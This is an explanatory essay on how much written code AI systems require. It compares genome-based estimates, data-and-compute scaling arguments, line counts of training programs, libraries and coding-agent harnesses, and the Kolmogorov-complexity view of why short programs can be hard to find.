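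Myers was right that nobody can work out the design of a brain from its genome. He also had good reason to distrust the estimate of a million lines, since nobody has a programming language that can express the brain's design at 25 bytes a line. But his objection doesn't refute Kurzweil's weaker claim that the inherited design contains a fairly small amount of information.

Evolution also took some 3.5 billion years to arrive at this design, and the genome's length does not show how many alternatives failed. Yudkowsky replies that natural selection is a very slow way to search. If two parents have sixteen children and only two survive to breed, selection has picked one in eight, which is worth three bits. He cites one calculation that puts the usual rate at about one bit per generation, though he mentions another that gives a higher rate. At one bit per twenty-year generation, selection would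 have produced 250,000 bits, or about 31 kilobytes, in the five million years since the split from chimpanzees.

So the step from ape to scientist may have been small. But developers also have to find what selection built before humans and chimpanzees split, or a substitute for it. As Turing pointed out, developers can search more cleverly than evolution because they can ask why an attempt failed. How long the search will take is unknown, since a short program can be very hard to find.

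Hanson objected that if someone improved the design of a group of humans and left them alone in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them, because its culture has accumulated so much more knowledge. Yudkowsky answered that culture helps only a brain that can absorb it. His example was Kanzi, an ape who learned a surprising amount by watching researchers teach his mother but never became a scientist. Byrnes adds that brains can create culture. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. Farming, science and computers all came from a single brain design that evolved before any of them existed.

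Human culture took a great many people thousands of years to create. A machine with only a human-like learning method would begin as something like a gifted infant and would need either the existing culture or a very long time. This only slightly weakens the claim that the code can be short, because people have already written down much of that culture and nobody has to type it in again. It gives more reason to doubt that a short program could become capable on its own quickly and with few resources.

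### Whether language models have such a core

Yudkowsky said in 2011 that the AI he imagined would very quickly absorb large amounts of information from the Internet. Language models learn in roughly this way, which is some evidence that the core of AI is a short program.

Language models do not learn as efficiently as people. Someone who heard 150 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would hear about a billion words in twenty years, and hardly anyone hears that many. A model trained on ten trillion words receives ten thousand times as many. One possible explanation is that training has to supply what people get from evolution as well as what they learn in childhood. The inherited information can't exceed 775 megabytes, which is small next to the weights of a large model, but discovering it may still take a great deal of data. Another possible explanation is that language models lack whatever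 makes human learning efficient.

In a discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky counted GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as some evidence for the view that progress would come from making models larger. It was not enough to convince him that the same architecture would match a human if developers gave it $3 \times 10^{14}$ weights and $10^{13}$ training samples.

Byrnes firmly believes that language models lack the core, and that developers are making up for it with huge amounts of computing and research labour. He expects a different method, closer to the brain's, to replace them. He thinks it could train from scratch on something like a single gaming GPU, and that once it did anything impressive, 0 to 30 person-years of further work would take it to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything. He says that *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast, has millions of person-years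 of research going into the same step. His estimate leaves out the work of getting the new method to do anything impressive, which he regards as most of the difficulty. He guessed that the method would probably arrive in 5 to 25 years.

In a long comment under his post, one reader disputes that a simple core means quick development. The commenter says that much of a modern language model has a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, yet it took many years of research to reach today's models. The commenter also expects a new method to work badly at first, need large clusters of chips, and be useful in combination with language models long before it runs well on one GPU. Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* points out that neuroscience is an old field and has not found the brain's core algorithm, "if that's even a thing".

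Byrnes replies that simple ideas can go undiscovered for a long time even when many people are looking for them. One of his examples in 2025 was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove despite a million-dollar prize. He argued that a proof could be hard to find without being complicated. His clearer example is causal inference, where confusion lasted for decades before Pearl and others found a simple framework.

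The dispute depends on whether the training method of language models counts as a compact core. If it does, a core can be short and still take years of research, trillions of words of training text and enormous computing power to turn into a capable system. If it doesn't, developers have made a great deal of progress without a compact core, and the human brain is still the only known example of the efficient learner that Byrnes has in mind.

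## The view that data and compute matter more than code

A third view holds that once developers have a learning method that works, a model's abilities depend on the data and computing used to train it, and hardly on the code. Two laboratories could write quite different training programs and still produce much the same model if they had the same data and enough chips. On this view, the length of either program would be almost useless as a measure of how hard the model was to build.

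### Learned programs in place of written ones

Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, named the idea in his 2017 essay "Software 2.0". *Data ex machina* (Boykis, 2017) summarises Software 1.0 as explicit instructions that a programmer writes, while Software 2.0 "is written in neural network weights". The programmer describes what a good program should do, for instance with a set of inputs and their correct outputs, and a computer searches for weights that fit. Karpathy compared training to compiling, which turns source code into a program a machine can run. In his comparison, the weights are the finished program, and the source is mainly the dataset but also includes the architecture, a skeleton whose details training fills in.

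A junk email filter can be built either way. In Software 1.0, a programmer writes rules about suspicious words and senders, and adds another rule whenever a new kind of junk gets through. In Software 2.0, the programmer trains a network on thousands of messages that people have marked as junk or genuine. When a new kind of junk gets through, they add examples of it and train the network again. The filter can improve for years without anyone changing the training code.

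People still have plenty to do. Full Stack Deep Learning's lecture notes, *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)*, divide the work between people who label data and ordinary programmers who maintain the tools for handling it. The abstract of another Karpathy talk, Tenstorrent's *Andrej Karpathy on Building the Software 2.0 Stack*, describes developers turning from designing algorithms to assembling large, varied and clean datasets. A line count misses the labelling, which may be most of the labour in such a project.

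Karpathy was describing a change in how programmers work. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), tried to explain why such changes keep happening. He argued that AI researchers usually plan as if their computing power will stay fixed. In that case, building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system, and it does help at first. But the price of computing falls exponentially, so far more of it becomes available soon after a typical project ends. General methods that can use the extra computing then overtake the systems that rely on built-in human knowledge.

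He gave four examples:

- **Chess.** The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves. This dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game.
- **Go.** Researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search, and the same thing happened about twenty years later, with the addition of learning from self-play.
- **Speech recognition.** In a 1970s competition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.
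- **Vision.** Programmers once told computers to look for edges and simple solid shapes. Modern networks learn what to look for.

Sutton agreed with Lenat and Hanson that a mind's contents are vast, and called them "tremendously, irredeemably complex". But he drew the opposite conclusion, that people should not try to write those contents down and should build in only the methods that can discover them. He named two methods, search and learning, that seem to keep improving with more computing. He didn't mention Cyc, but it is a nearly pure example of what he warned against.

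Sutton's lesson is about which code to write, and it is less dismissive of code than it may sound, because someone still has to find the general methods. In his account of speech recognition, computing power helped only once "a means was found to put it to good use". Modern vision networks also keep some human knowledge, such as convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector all over an image. All four of his examples are fields where a general method eventually worked best. He doesn't discuss general methods that used a lot of computing power and failed, so the lesson is more useful for ruling out approaches than for picking the right one.

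### The same code on different data

James Betker (2023), an engineer who had been at OpenAI for almost a year, stated the most extreme version of the view in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*. Drawing on his experience of training models, he wrote that nearly every model with enough weights and training time "converges to the same point" if trained on the same data. His examples were image generators. Some remove random noise step by step, while others produce an image piece by piece, and their internal structures differ too, but he found that they ended up producing the same images. He concluded that the dataset alone determines how a model behaves, and that a name like ChatGPT or Claude really refers to a dataset.

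Betker's post gives no measurements, and its claim is conditional on "enough weights and training time". Suppose one architecture reaches a given quality after $10^{24}$ operations and another needs $10^{26}$. They converge, as he says, but the second costs a hundred times as much to train, perhaps more than anyone can afford. Betker allowed for this when he described everything except the dataset as a means of using compute efficiently. His claim is therefore about what the finished model is like, and code could still greatly change the cost of training it. The claim also can't hold for every architecture, because a model that sees only the previous three words will never learn to follow a long argument, however long it trains.

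The same code can learn very different tasks from different data. A transformer learns to continue sequences of symbols, and its code doesn't depend on what the symbols stand for. It learns to play chess when trained on the written moves of games, and to translate when trained on English sentences followed by their French versions. It can also learn to model proteins, which are chains of about twenty kinds of amino acid that biologists write as letters. The programmer changes the list of symbols and the training files, and can leave most of the rest alone. The pseudonymous writer Gwern adds in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3, that the same simple architecture can compete with the best specialised designs for images.

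The best system in a field may still need special code. The strongest chess programs also search through future moves, and the designers of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, built parts of its network around the geometry of molecules. So although reusing the same code across fields shows that data can determine what kind of ability a model gets, the code may still affect how good the model is.

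In Patel's 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, credits broader training data with helping GPT-2 generalize better than the first GPT model. OpenAI, where he worked at the time, had trained the first model on a narrow range of literary text, and its skill did not carry over well to other kinds of writing. The company trained GPT-2 on web pages that people had linked to on the discussion site Reddit. Amodei recalled that when he gave GPT-2 a list of house sizes and prices, it roughly continued the pattern, although nobody had trained it to do that. But GPT-2 was also more than ten times the size of the first model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of broader data from that of size.

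### GPT-2 and GPT-3

The usual example of the effect of scale is the step from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to GPT-3 a year later. The code changed very little. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes the method for GPT-3 as similar to the one for GPT-2, "with relatively straightforward scaling up" of the model, the dataset and the length of training. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) lists one difference in architecture, the attention patterns, which determine which earlier parts of the text each layer can use.

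The standard estimate of training compute is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. Each weight takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training code works out how to adjust the weights. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and processed 300 billion tokens, which gives $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ operations. This agrees with the figure in *The Scaling Hypothesis* of 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day's work at $10^{15}$ operations a second.

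GPT-2's compute is harder to estimate. *Why Do Neural Language Models Still Need Commonsense Knowledge* (2022) puts the model's training text at 40 gigabytes, or about 10 billion tokens at four characters per token.

| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1.5 billion | 175 billion | 117 |
| Training tokens | about 10 billion per pass through the text | 300 billion in total | 30 |
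| Training compute (operations) | about $9 \times 10^{19}$ per pass | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ in total | 3,500 |

GPT-2 may have been trained on its text many times. With ten passes, the compute ratio would fall to about 350, still far larger than the change in the code.

The difference in ability was large as well. GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a test of answering a series of questions about a passage. GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples in its prompt and 85 with a few. It could also do three-digit arithmetic and use a made-up word in a sentence after seeing its definition once. With a few examples, it got 71.2% right on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. That was the best result for any system answering from memory, including systems trained specially for the task.

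GPT-3 was trained on more text than GPT-2, and the text was more varied, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of size. Brown and colleagues came closer to isolating it by training eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million weights to 175 billion. On most tasks, scores rose fairly smoothly with the number of weights. The versions differ mostly in settings such as the number of layers, which is 12 in the smallest and 96 in the largest, although running the largest takes much more engineering.

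### What scaling still needs from code

Amodei said in the interview that he still holds a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, which is that clever new techniques don't matter very much and only about seven things do. Four of them are the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, and the length of training. The fifth is an objective that keeps working at very large scale, where the objective is the score that training tries to improve. The last two concern numerical stability, which stops the numbers inside a large network from growing or shrinking until learning breaks down.

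The last three items on that list are methods, and someone had to invent them. They may add only a few lines to a program, but without them extra chips would be of little use. The same goes for the transformer. Brown and colleagues recount how researchers moved from learned word representations, fed into a separate architecture for each task, to recurrent networks and then to transformers that could handle many tasks. A recurrent network has to process the words in a passage one after another, while a transformer in training processes them all at once. This lets developers spread the arithmetic over many chips, so money for more chips became much more useful after researchers invented the transformer.

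Running all those chips also takes software, which can require far more code than the training loop itself. At 16 bits each, GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes, roughly ten times what one AI chip could hold in 2020, so programmers had to divide the model among many chips and make them exchange results at every step. Larger clusters also break down more often. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 50,000 will lose one about every 53 minutes. The software must detect the failure, replace the chip and resume from a saved copy without corrupting the model.

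*The Scaling Hypothesis* calls GPT-3's architecture obsolete and says OpenAI kept it mostly because engineers had already debugged the infrastructure around it. OpenAI still produced the best language model in the world with this outdated design, which supports Betker's view. But the company also valued working software for large training runs enough to keep the design, which suggests that code matters too.

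### Gains after pre-training

Much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning after pre-training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who worked on GPT-3, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) why pre-training loss, the usual measure of scaling, doesn't capture this progress. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, but it doesn't reflect what the model learns after pre-training.

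The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss, but o1 and o3 are more capable. Between GPT-4o and o3, the capability score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. Three Claude Sonnet models show a similar but smaller rise, from 130 to 140.

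The timing of wider progress fits this account. The research group Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the previous two. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with a greater focus on reinforcement learning. The group's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

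These results refute the idea that a bigger pre-training run is all that matters. They are weaker evidence against the broader view that data and compute matter more than code, because reinforcement learning also uses data and compute. Amodei says scores on many kinds of task rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time, so each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points. He regards this as the same kind of scaling as before. But his colleague Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms and not just from more compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

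Reinforcement learning also makes data and code harder to separate. Each practice task needs an environment, such as a simulated office program or a set of tests for a piece of code, and a way to grade the result. Karpathy has since written that a model can practise a task well if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic score. O'Reilly describes Karpathy's newer contrast this way: "Software 1.0 easily automates what you can specify", while Software 2.0 automates what you can verify. O'Reilly also warns that verification may prove harder than training the model. People or AI tools have to write much of the software that meets these conditions. In Karpathy's terms this software is part of the dataset, but it is also source code, and it can keep growing while the training program stays short.

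Patel questioned this work in his interview with Amodei. Paraphrasing Sutton, who is sceptical of language models, he said that a machine with the true core of human learning would not need custom environments to learn Excel or a web browser. Amodei answered that developers want enough variety in the environments for the model to generalise to tasks it has never practised, as GPT-2 did once its training text was broad enough. If he is right, the number of environments people must write should grow much more slowly than the number of tasks the model can do. But if the view Patel paraphrased is right, developers will have to keep writing new environments for each kind of work, which would bring back some of the labour that learning from data was supposed to remove.

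## How large the code of real AI systems is

The people who hold the three views have often measured different things. Lenat counted the facts his team typed in, Carmack counted the code that somebody still has to write, and Betker thought the dataset determined nearly everything. A working AI product has a training program, the libraries it calls, code that prepares the data, software that customers use, and weights. These differ in size by factors of thousands or more, so someone who says AI takes a few hundred lines and someone who says it takes millions can both be right.

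### Training programs a few pages long

Andrej Karpathy has spent about a decade writing ever simpler programs that train language models. The shortest is Karpathy's *microgpt*, which he published in February 2026. It is a single file of 200 lines of Python and uses no outside libraries. The file contains:

- a tokenizer, which turns characters into numbers;
- a routine that works out how much each weight contributed to the error;
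- a small network modelled on GPT-2;
- a rule for adjusting the weights;
- the training loop, and another loop that generates text.

Karpathy says this is the full algorithm and "everything else is just efficiency".

The model is a toy. The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), a summary of the original post, reports that it has 4,192 weights and trains for 1,000 steps, using one name per step from a dataset of 32,000. Efficiency matters a great deal for anything larger. Plain Python runs roughly ten million simple operations a second, so GPT-3's training run of $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ operations would take about a billion years.

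Karpathy's earlier programs run much faster because they use PyTorch, the most widely used deep-learning library, for the arithmetic. *minGPT* has about 300 lines. According to its notes, most of the remaining complexity comes from batching, which means processing many pieces of text together so that the chips stay busy. *nanoGPT* has about 300 lines for the training loop and another 300 for the model. On one machine with eight chips, *nanoGPT* can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, in about four days.

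Andrej Karpathy's nanochat covers the whole process, from training a tokenizer to a web page where a user can talk to the finished model, in around 8,000 lines of code (Willison, 2025). Four hours of training on chips rented at $24 an hour costs about $100 and produces a model that can more or less hold a conversation. Training for twelve hours costs about $290 and produces a model slightly better than GPT-2, without needing any more code.

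### Training frameworks

Developers use frameworks to divide the training of the largest models among thousands of chips. Megatron-LM, from the chip company NVIDIA, is one of the best known. NVIDIA reports using the framework's core code to train models with 2 billion to 462 billion weights, on up to 6,144 chips. The framework is the same length whether it trains the smallest of these models or the largest, which has 231 times as many weights.

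The length of a framework also depends on how its programmers organised it. *TorchTitan* (2024) describes a framework with many of the features of Megatron-LM and its Microsoft counterpart, DeepSpeed, but considerably less complex code. *AXLearn* (2025) illustrates where extra lines come from with the example of adding rotary position embedding, a way of encoding each word's position in a text. In Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, programmers have to pass the new settings down through many modules, and each attention module must handle every kind of position embedding. The number of lines to change can therefore grow with the number of modules multiplied by the number of kinds, so ten modules and three kinds could require thirty edits.

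Effort varies within a single framework too. *PithTrain* (2026) measures how much work it takes AI coding agents to extend such systems. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, took 163 turns to add one published method to Megatron-LM and 527 to add another.

### The libraries underneath

The frameworks are built on general deep-learning libraries, which are far longer. Factory, a company that automatically generates guides to public code, counts about 570,000 lines of Python in PyTorch, 1.19 million of C++ and 110,000 of CUDA, the language for programming NVIDIA's chips, for a total of roughly 1.9 million. OpenNN's *Source lines of code*, a comparison by the makers of a much smaller rival library, gives 920,576 for PyTorch because it excludes Python, blank lines and comments.

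The totals for TensorFlow, Google's library, are even further apart. *Flashlight* (2022) counted 1.3 million lines in its core parts, and OpenNN counted 1.8 million. Open Hub, a site that tracks open-source projects, lists 4.4 million, or 6.0 million with comments and blank lines. Some of the difference is growth since 2022, but much of it comes from different rules about which files and languages to include. A forecaster who uses one of these totals without checking what it includes could be off by a factor of three.

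Any one model needs very little of this code. *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (2022) makes this point in general terms. Karpathy's llm.c, from April 2024, suggests how little may be enough. According to Willison, llm.c trains GPT-2 in just over 1,000 lines of C, running directly on NVIDIA's software without PyTorch. PyTorch has about 1,900 times as many lines, but it also has to support many other kinds of models and chips.

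Even llm.c needs a compiler, drivers for the chips and an operating system. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines, but many of them belong to drivers for devices that no AI cluster contains. NVIDIA keeps the source code of much of its software closed, so outsiders can't count the lines in the whole stack.

### The rest of a deployed system

The usual source for the claim that learning code is a small part of an AI system is a paper by engineers at Google. In 2015 Sculley, Holt and colleagues, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, drew a small black box for the machine-learning code and surrounded it with much larger boxes for the infrastructure it needs. They described several things that fill those larger boxes:

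- **Glue code** moves data into and out of a general-purpose learning package.
- **Pipeline jungles** grow when a team keeps adding data sources, until preparing the data takes a tangle of scraping, merging and sampling steps.
- **Configuration** can take up far more lines than the ordinary code. One setting might record that a certain input was wrong for three days in September, and another that a second input doesn't exist before October.

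People often repeat the paper's figure of 5% learning code and 95% glue code, but the paper says only that a mature system "might end up" that way and doesn't report a line count. Its main subject was maintenance. The engineers found machine-learning systems fairly quick to build but expensive to maintain, partly because changing one input can alter how the model uses all the others. They called this "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

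Later work supports the general pattern. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) still assumes it, and cites studies in which data, integration and operations caused more trouble than modelling. *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems* (2024) examined 2,928 systems that use machine learning. Their median size was 12,000 lines of code and the mean was 34,000, with one outlier of 10 million.

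In 2015, Sculley and his colleagues had in mind teams that trained a model for their own product and had to keep retraining it as the data changed. Many products now send requests to a general model that another company trained, so they contain no learning code. That company does the data work once for many products.

Line count has also become a weaker measure of labour. *VibeTensor* (2026) describes deep-learning system software written entirely by AI agents, with 63,543 non-blank lines in its core. People would need about 16 person-years to develop a program of that length, according to the COCOMO formula for simple projects.

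### Coding agents

Coding agents give outsiders a rare look at the software around a leading model. A coding agent combines a language model with a harness, the program that gives the model its instructions, runs the model's commands and returns the results. OpenAI publishes the source of its Codex harness. Anthropic doesn't publish the source of its harness, Claude Code, but at the end of March 2026 it accidentally released a file from which anyone could recover it. VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked* (2026) gives the size as about 512,000 lines. *Inside Claude Code* adds that the code spanned 1,900 files and that an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the leak.

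Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dive into Claude Code*, found a simple loop at the centre of the program that calls the model, runs the tools the model has chosen, and repeats. Most of the code around the loop handles other matters, such as a permission system with seven modes and a five-layer process for shortening long conversations. They cite an estimate by outside programmers that 1.6% of the code is "AI decision logic", which would be about 8,000 lines. The figure resembles the 5% from 2015 but measures something different, because none of Claude Code's 1.6% trains a model.

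*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven harnesses. Codex was the largest, with about 1.1 million lines. Its connections to other programs, plugins and voice features take up hundreds of thousands of those lines. About three-fifths of the code in OpenCode, an open-source rival, is for the interfaces through which people and programs use it. The research program mini-SWE-agent is at the other end of the range, with about 5,000 lines in its whole source tree and essential parts that fit in roughly 100.

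### Weights

A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at 2 bytes per weight. The Codex source would take up 44 megabytes at 40 bytes per line, so the weights are about 45,000 times as large. This ratio depends almost entirely on scale. In microgpt, the code and the weights would each take up about 8 kilobytes. In nanoGPT's version of GPT-2, the weights are about 10,000 times as large as the training program.

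These file sizes overstate what a model has learned, because engineers can often compress a network tenfold or more. They can remove connections that contribute little, or train a small network to imitate a large one. In the LessWrong discussion that Issa Rice started, Gwern gave the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and other board games. He had once loosely estimated its network at 300 megabytes, and thought one a tenth the size would play about as well. It might be possible to cut the size tenfold again if the program used more computing during play to search a move or two further ahead.

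Even after a hundredfold reduction, a 2-terabyte model would take up 20 gigabytes, more than 400 times the size of the Codex source. But Gwern also pointed out that, as far as anyone knew, the only way to get the small network was to train the large one first. The original size is therefore a better guide to what it took to make the model, though the compressed size may be a better measure of what the model holds.

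The main counts are:

| Layer | Example | Size | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training program | microgpt | 200 lines | 2026 | Karpathy |
| Training program | minGPT | about 300 lines | 2020 | *minGPT* |
| Training program | nanoGPT | about 600 lines | 2023 | *nanoGPT* |
| Training program | llm.c | just over 1,000 lines | 2024 | Willison |
| Training program, chat interface included | nanochat | around 8,000 lines | 2025 | Willison |
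| Library | VibeTensor, core only | 63,543 lines | 2026 | *VibeTensor* |
| Library | PyTorch | about 1.9 million lines | 2026 | Factory |
| Library | TensorFlow | 4.4 million lines | 2025 | Open Hub |
| Product software | mini-SWE-agent | about 5,000 lines | 2026 | Barbaste and colleagues |
| Product software | Claude Code | about 512,000 lines | 2026 | VentureBeat |
| Product software | Codex | about 1.1 million lines | 2026 | Barbaste and colleagues |
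| Weights | A trillion, at 2 bytes each | 2 terabytes | n/a | Calculation |
| Training code and data pipelines | Leading closed models | Secret | n/a | n/a |

### Which layers to count

The people who answered Rice disagreed about whether to count libraries. One wanted to count them along with some measure of the hardware. Another agreed that libraries should count, and pointed to the work done by ready-made parts such as the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the weights. Steven Byrnes, who preferred to count programmer-hours, thought the size of PyTorch was irrelevant because nobody has to rewrite it for each new subject a system learns.

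Karpathy's programs mostly support Byrnes. microgpt has only 200 lines, even though it includes its own optimizer. So the ideas that a training script borrows from its library take few lines to write, and most of the library's code is there for speed and variety. But speed is necessary at the scale of a leading model. A team without any libraries would have to write much more code than microgpt contains, but far less than 1.9 million lines.

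For a team starting now, the useful count is the code it still has to write, including new training code, data preparation, and any changes needed to make a large cluster work. It excludes Linux and PyTorch, which the team can download for free. A historian who wants to know why nobody built GPT-3 in 1990 should also count the deep learning libraries and chip software that did not exist then, but only the parts that such a model uses.

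An estimate of what a product costs to build should include the code written for customers, but that code is a poor measure of how hard the underlying intelligence was to create. A permission system matters to a company that gives an agent access to its files, but the model would be just as capable without it. The practice environments for reinforcement learning are harder to classify because they are both source code and training data. An estimate of the labour should include them, even if the laboratory stores them with its datasets.

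Weights don't belong in a count of written code, because nobody wrote them. Including them would also make the count nearly useless for comparing programs. At 40 bytes a line, 2 terabytes of weights would come to 50 billion lines, so the total would be almost the same whether the training program had 200 lines or two million.

Line counts are a rough guide to effort even within one layer. Contributors to the public Codex repository merged 7,524 sets of changes between April 2025 and June 2026. Epoch AI asked AI models to estimate how long each set would have taken an engineer without AI tools, and told them that lines of code are "a weak signal". It explained that renaming something in 500 lines is quick, but 60 lines of subtle logic can take a day.

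### Whether size tracks capability

Liu and Han (2026) tested harnesses fairly directly in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by running seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. All seven attempted the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public software projects, and four also attempted most of the rest. Automatic tests checked whether the agent had solved each task. Liu and Han also repeated identical runs to see how much scores vary by chance.

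Claude Code has roughly a hundred times as many lines as mini-SWE-agent, going by the source from March. On the larger set of tasks, averaged over four models, its pass rate was 0.2 percentage points higher (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2). It was slightly behind with two of Alibaba's Qwen models and slightly ahead with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Opus 5.5. Changing the model mattered far more. In Claude Code, the pass rate was about 70% with the weakest of the four models and 95% with the strongest (on a slightly smaller set of tasks). On the 45 hardest tasks, the weakest model solved 10 to 15, depending on the harness and the run, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38.

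The harness did make a difference with some models. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points. The deficit coincided with answers that hit a length limit, which OpenCode did not ask the model to continue. One small missing feature can evidently matter more than hundreds of thousands of lines elsewhere in a program. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks.

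Other researchers have found bigger differences. In one comparison that Liu and Han discuss, the scores of five harnesses using the same model spanned 27.4 points. But one of those harnesses scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so the comparison partly measured how well each harness was connected to the benchmark.

Longer programs also did no better in developers' own scores from spring 2026. Barbaste and colleagues list more than 74% for mini-SWE-agent, 72.7% for Claude Code and 69.1% for Codex, so the shorter the program, the higher the score. The developers used different models, so this ranking shows little about the harnesses. Still, if more code brought a large advantage, it would probably have appeared in at least one of the two kinds of comparison. These tests measure only finished tasks, so they would miss most of the benefit of better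 security or a more convenient interface.

The length of a training program has no clear relation to the capability of the model it produces. nanoGPT trains a version of GPT-2 with about 600 lines of Python, and llm.c does so with just over 1,000 lines of C. nanochat is much longer and can produce a somewhat better model, but only when it runs for long enough, and some of its code is for the chat interface. The size of a library can't explain differences in capability between models that share it, because PyTorch has the same number of lines whether someone uses it for a junk email filter or a language model.

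The number of weights is a better measure, at least within one model family. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3's scores rose fairly steadily from its smallest version to its largest. The relation between weights and scores is looser across families and generations. In Liu and Han's tests, Qwen3.8-27B, with 27 billion weights, beat the older Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with 35 billion, in all three harnesses. The older model uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token, so having more weights did not mean it did more arithmetic.

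Nobody outside the leading laboratories can run such a comparison on the code that trains their best models. The Claude Code leak exposed a program that calls Claude, not the code that trained it, and OpenAI's public repository is likewise for the Codex harness. The closed laboratories' training programs could be ten times as long as the published frameworks, or shorter. Their data pipelines are also private, and engineers have said since 2015 that data preparation is one of the places where code accumulates.

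## Why a short program can be hard to find and costly to run

Karpathy's microgpt takes up about 8 kilobytes, but even a program that small can be extremely hard to find and take an enormous amount of computing to run.

### The shortest program

Kolmogorov complexity is the formal name for description length. Take a computer $U$ that can run any program, and write $|p|$ for the length of a program $p$ in bits. The complexity of a string of bits $x$ is

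$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}$$

A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line loop can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost always have a complexity of about a million bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a counting argument to show that fewer than one random string in a thousand has a program even ten bits shorter than itself.

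The choice of computer matters only up to a constant. Bennett (1994), in *Complexity in the Universe*, explains that a program for one machine will run on another if it starts with a fixed piece of code that simulates the first machine. (The cell simulator in the genome argument plays the same part.)

Someone can prove that a string has a short program by producing one, but proving that it has none is usually impossible. By a theorem of the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, every consistent formal system of proof has a limit $L$, and nobody can use the system to prove that a particular string has a complexity above $L$. Finzi and colleagues put the limit at no more than a few thousand on typical machines, whereas leading models hold terabytes. If their estimate is right, nobody can prove in such a system that a leading model's weights could not have come from a 10-kilobyte program. That is no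 reason to think such a program exists, and if it did, it might take longer than the age of the universe to run.

### Blind search and guided search

The simplest way to find a program is to try them all. There are $2^{n+1}-1$ programs of up to $n$ bits. Shane Legg uses this count in a proof in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). There are $2^{80{,}000}$, or about $10^{24{,}082}$, programs of exactly ten kilobytes (80,000 bits). A computer that had tested $10^{18}$ programs a second since the Big Bang would by now have tested all programs up to about 15 bytes long. In practice each test would also take far longer, because checking whether a learning program works requires training something with it.

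The figure of $2^n$ is a worst case, because many programs do the same thing with different variable names. If one program in $2^k$ works, a random search takes about $2^k$ trials on average. But even if only a tenth of the 80,000 bits mattered, the search would need about $10^{2{,}408}$ trials.

People find programs because they see signs of progress along the way. Suppose a program needs ten ideas, each chosen from a million options. If nothing works until all ten are in place, there are $10^{60}$ combinations to try, but if each idea improves the results by itself, ten million trials are enough. Turing was relying on such signs when he expected an experimenter to search faster than evolution.

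Training is a guided search too. At 16 bits each, GPT-3's 175 billion weights come to 2.8 trillion bits, far too many to guess. Training found good values in about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations because each step calculates how to adjust all the weights at once to reduce the error. *Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay on why neural networks work, proposes that this search often ends in something like a compact algorithm. In one example, researchers trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network first memorised the pairs it had seen and did no better than chance on the rest. Much later in training, it began to get the unseen pairs right, and by then its weights contained a method that places numbers on a circle and adds their angles. Nobody had written that method or included it in the data. The essay presents the general claim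 as a hypothesis, and it is still unclear why training finds such solutions.

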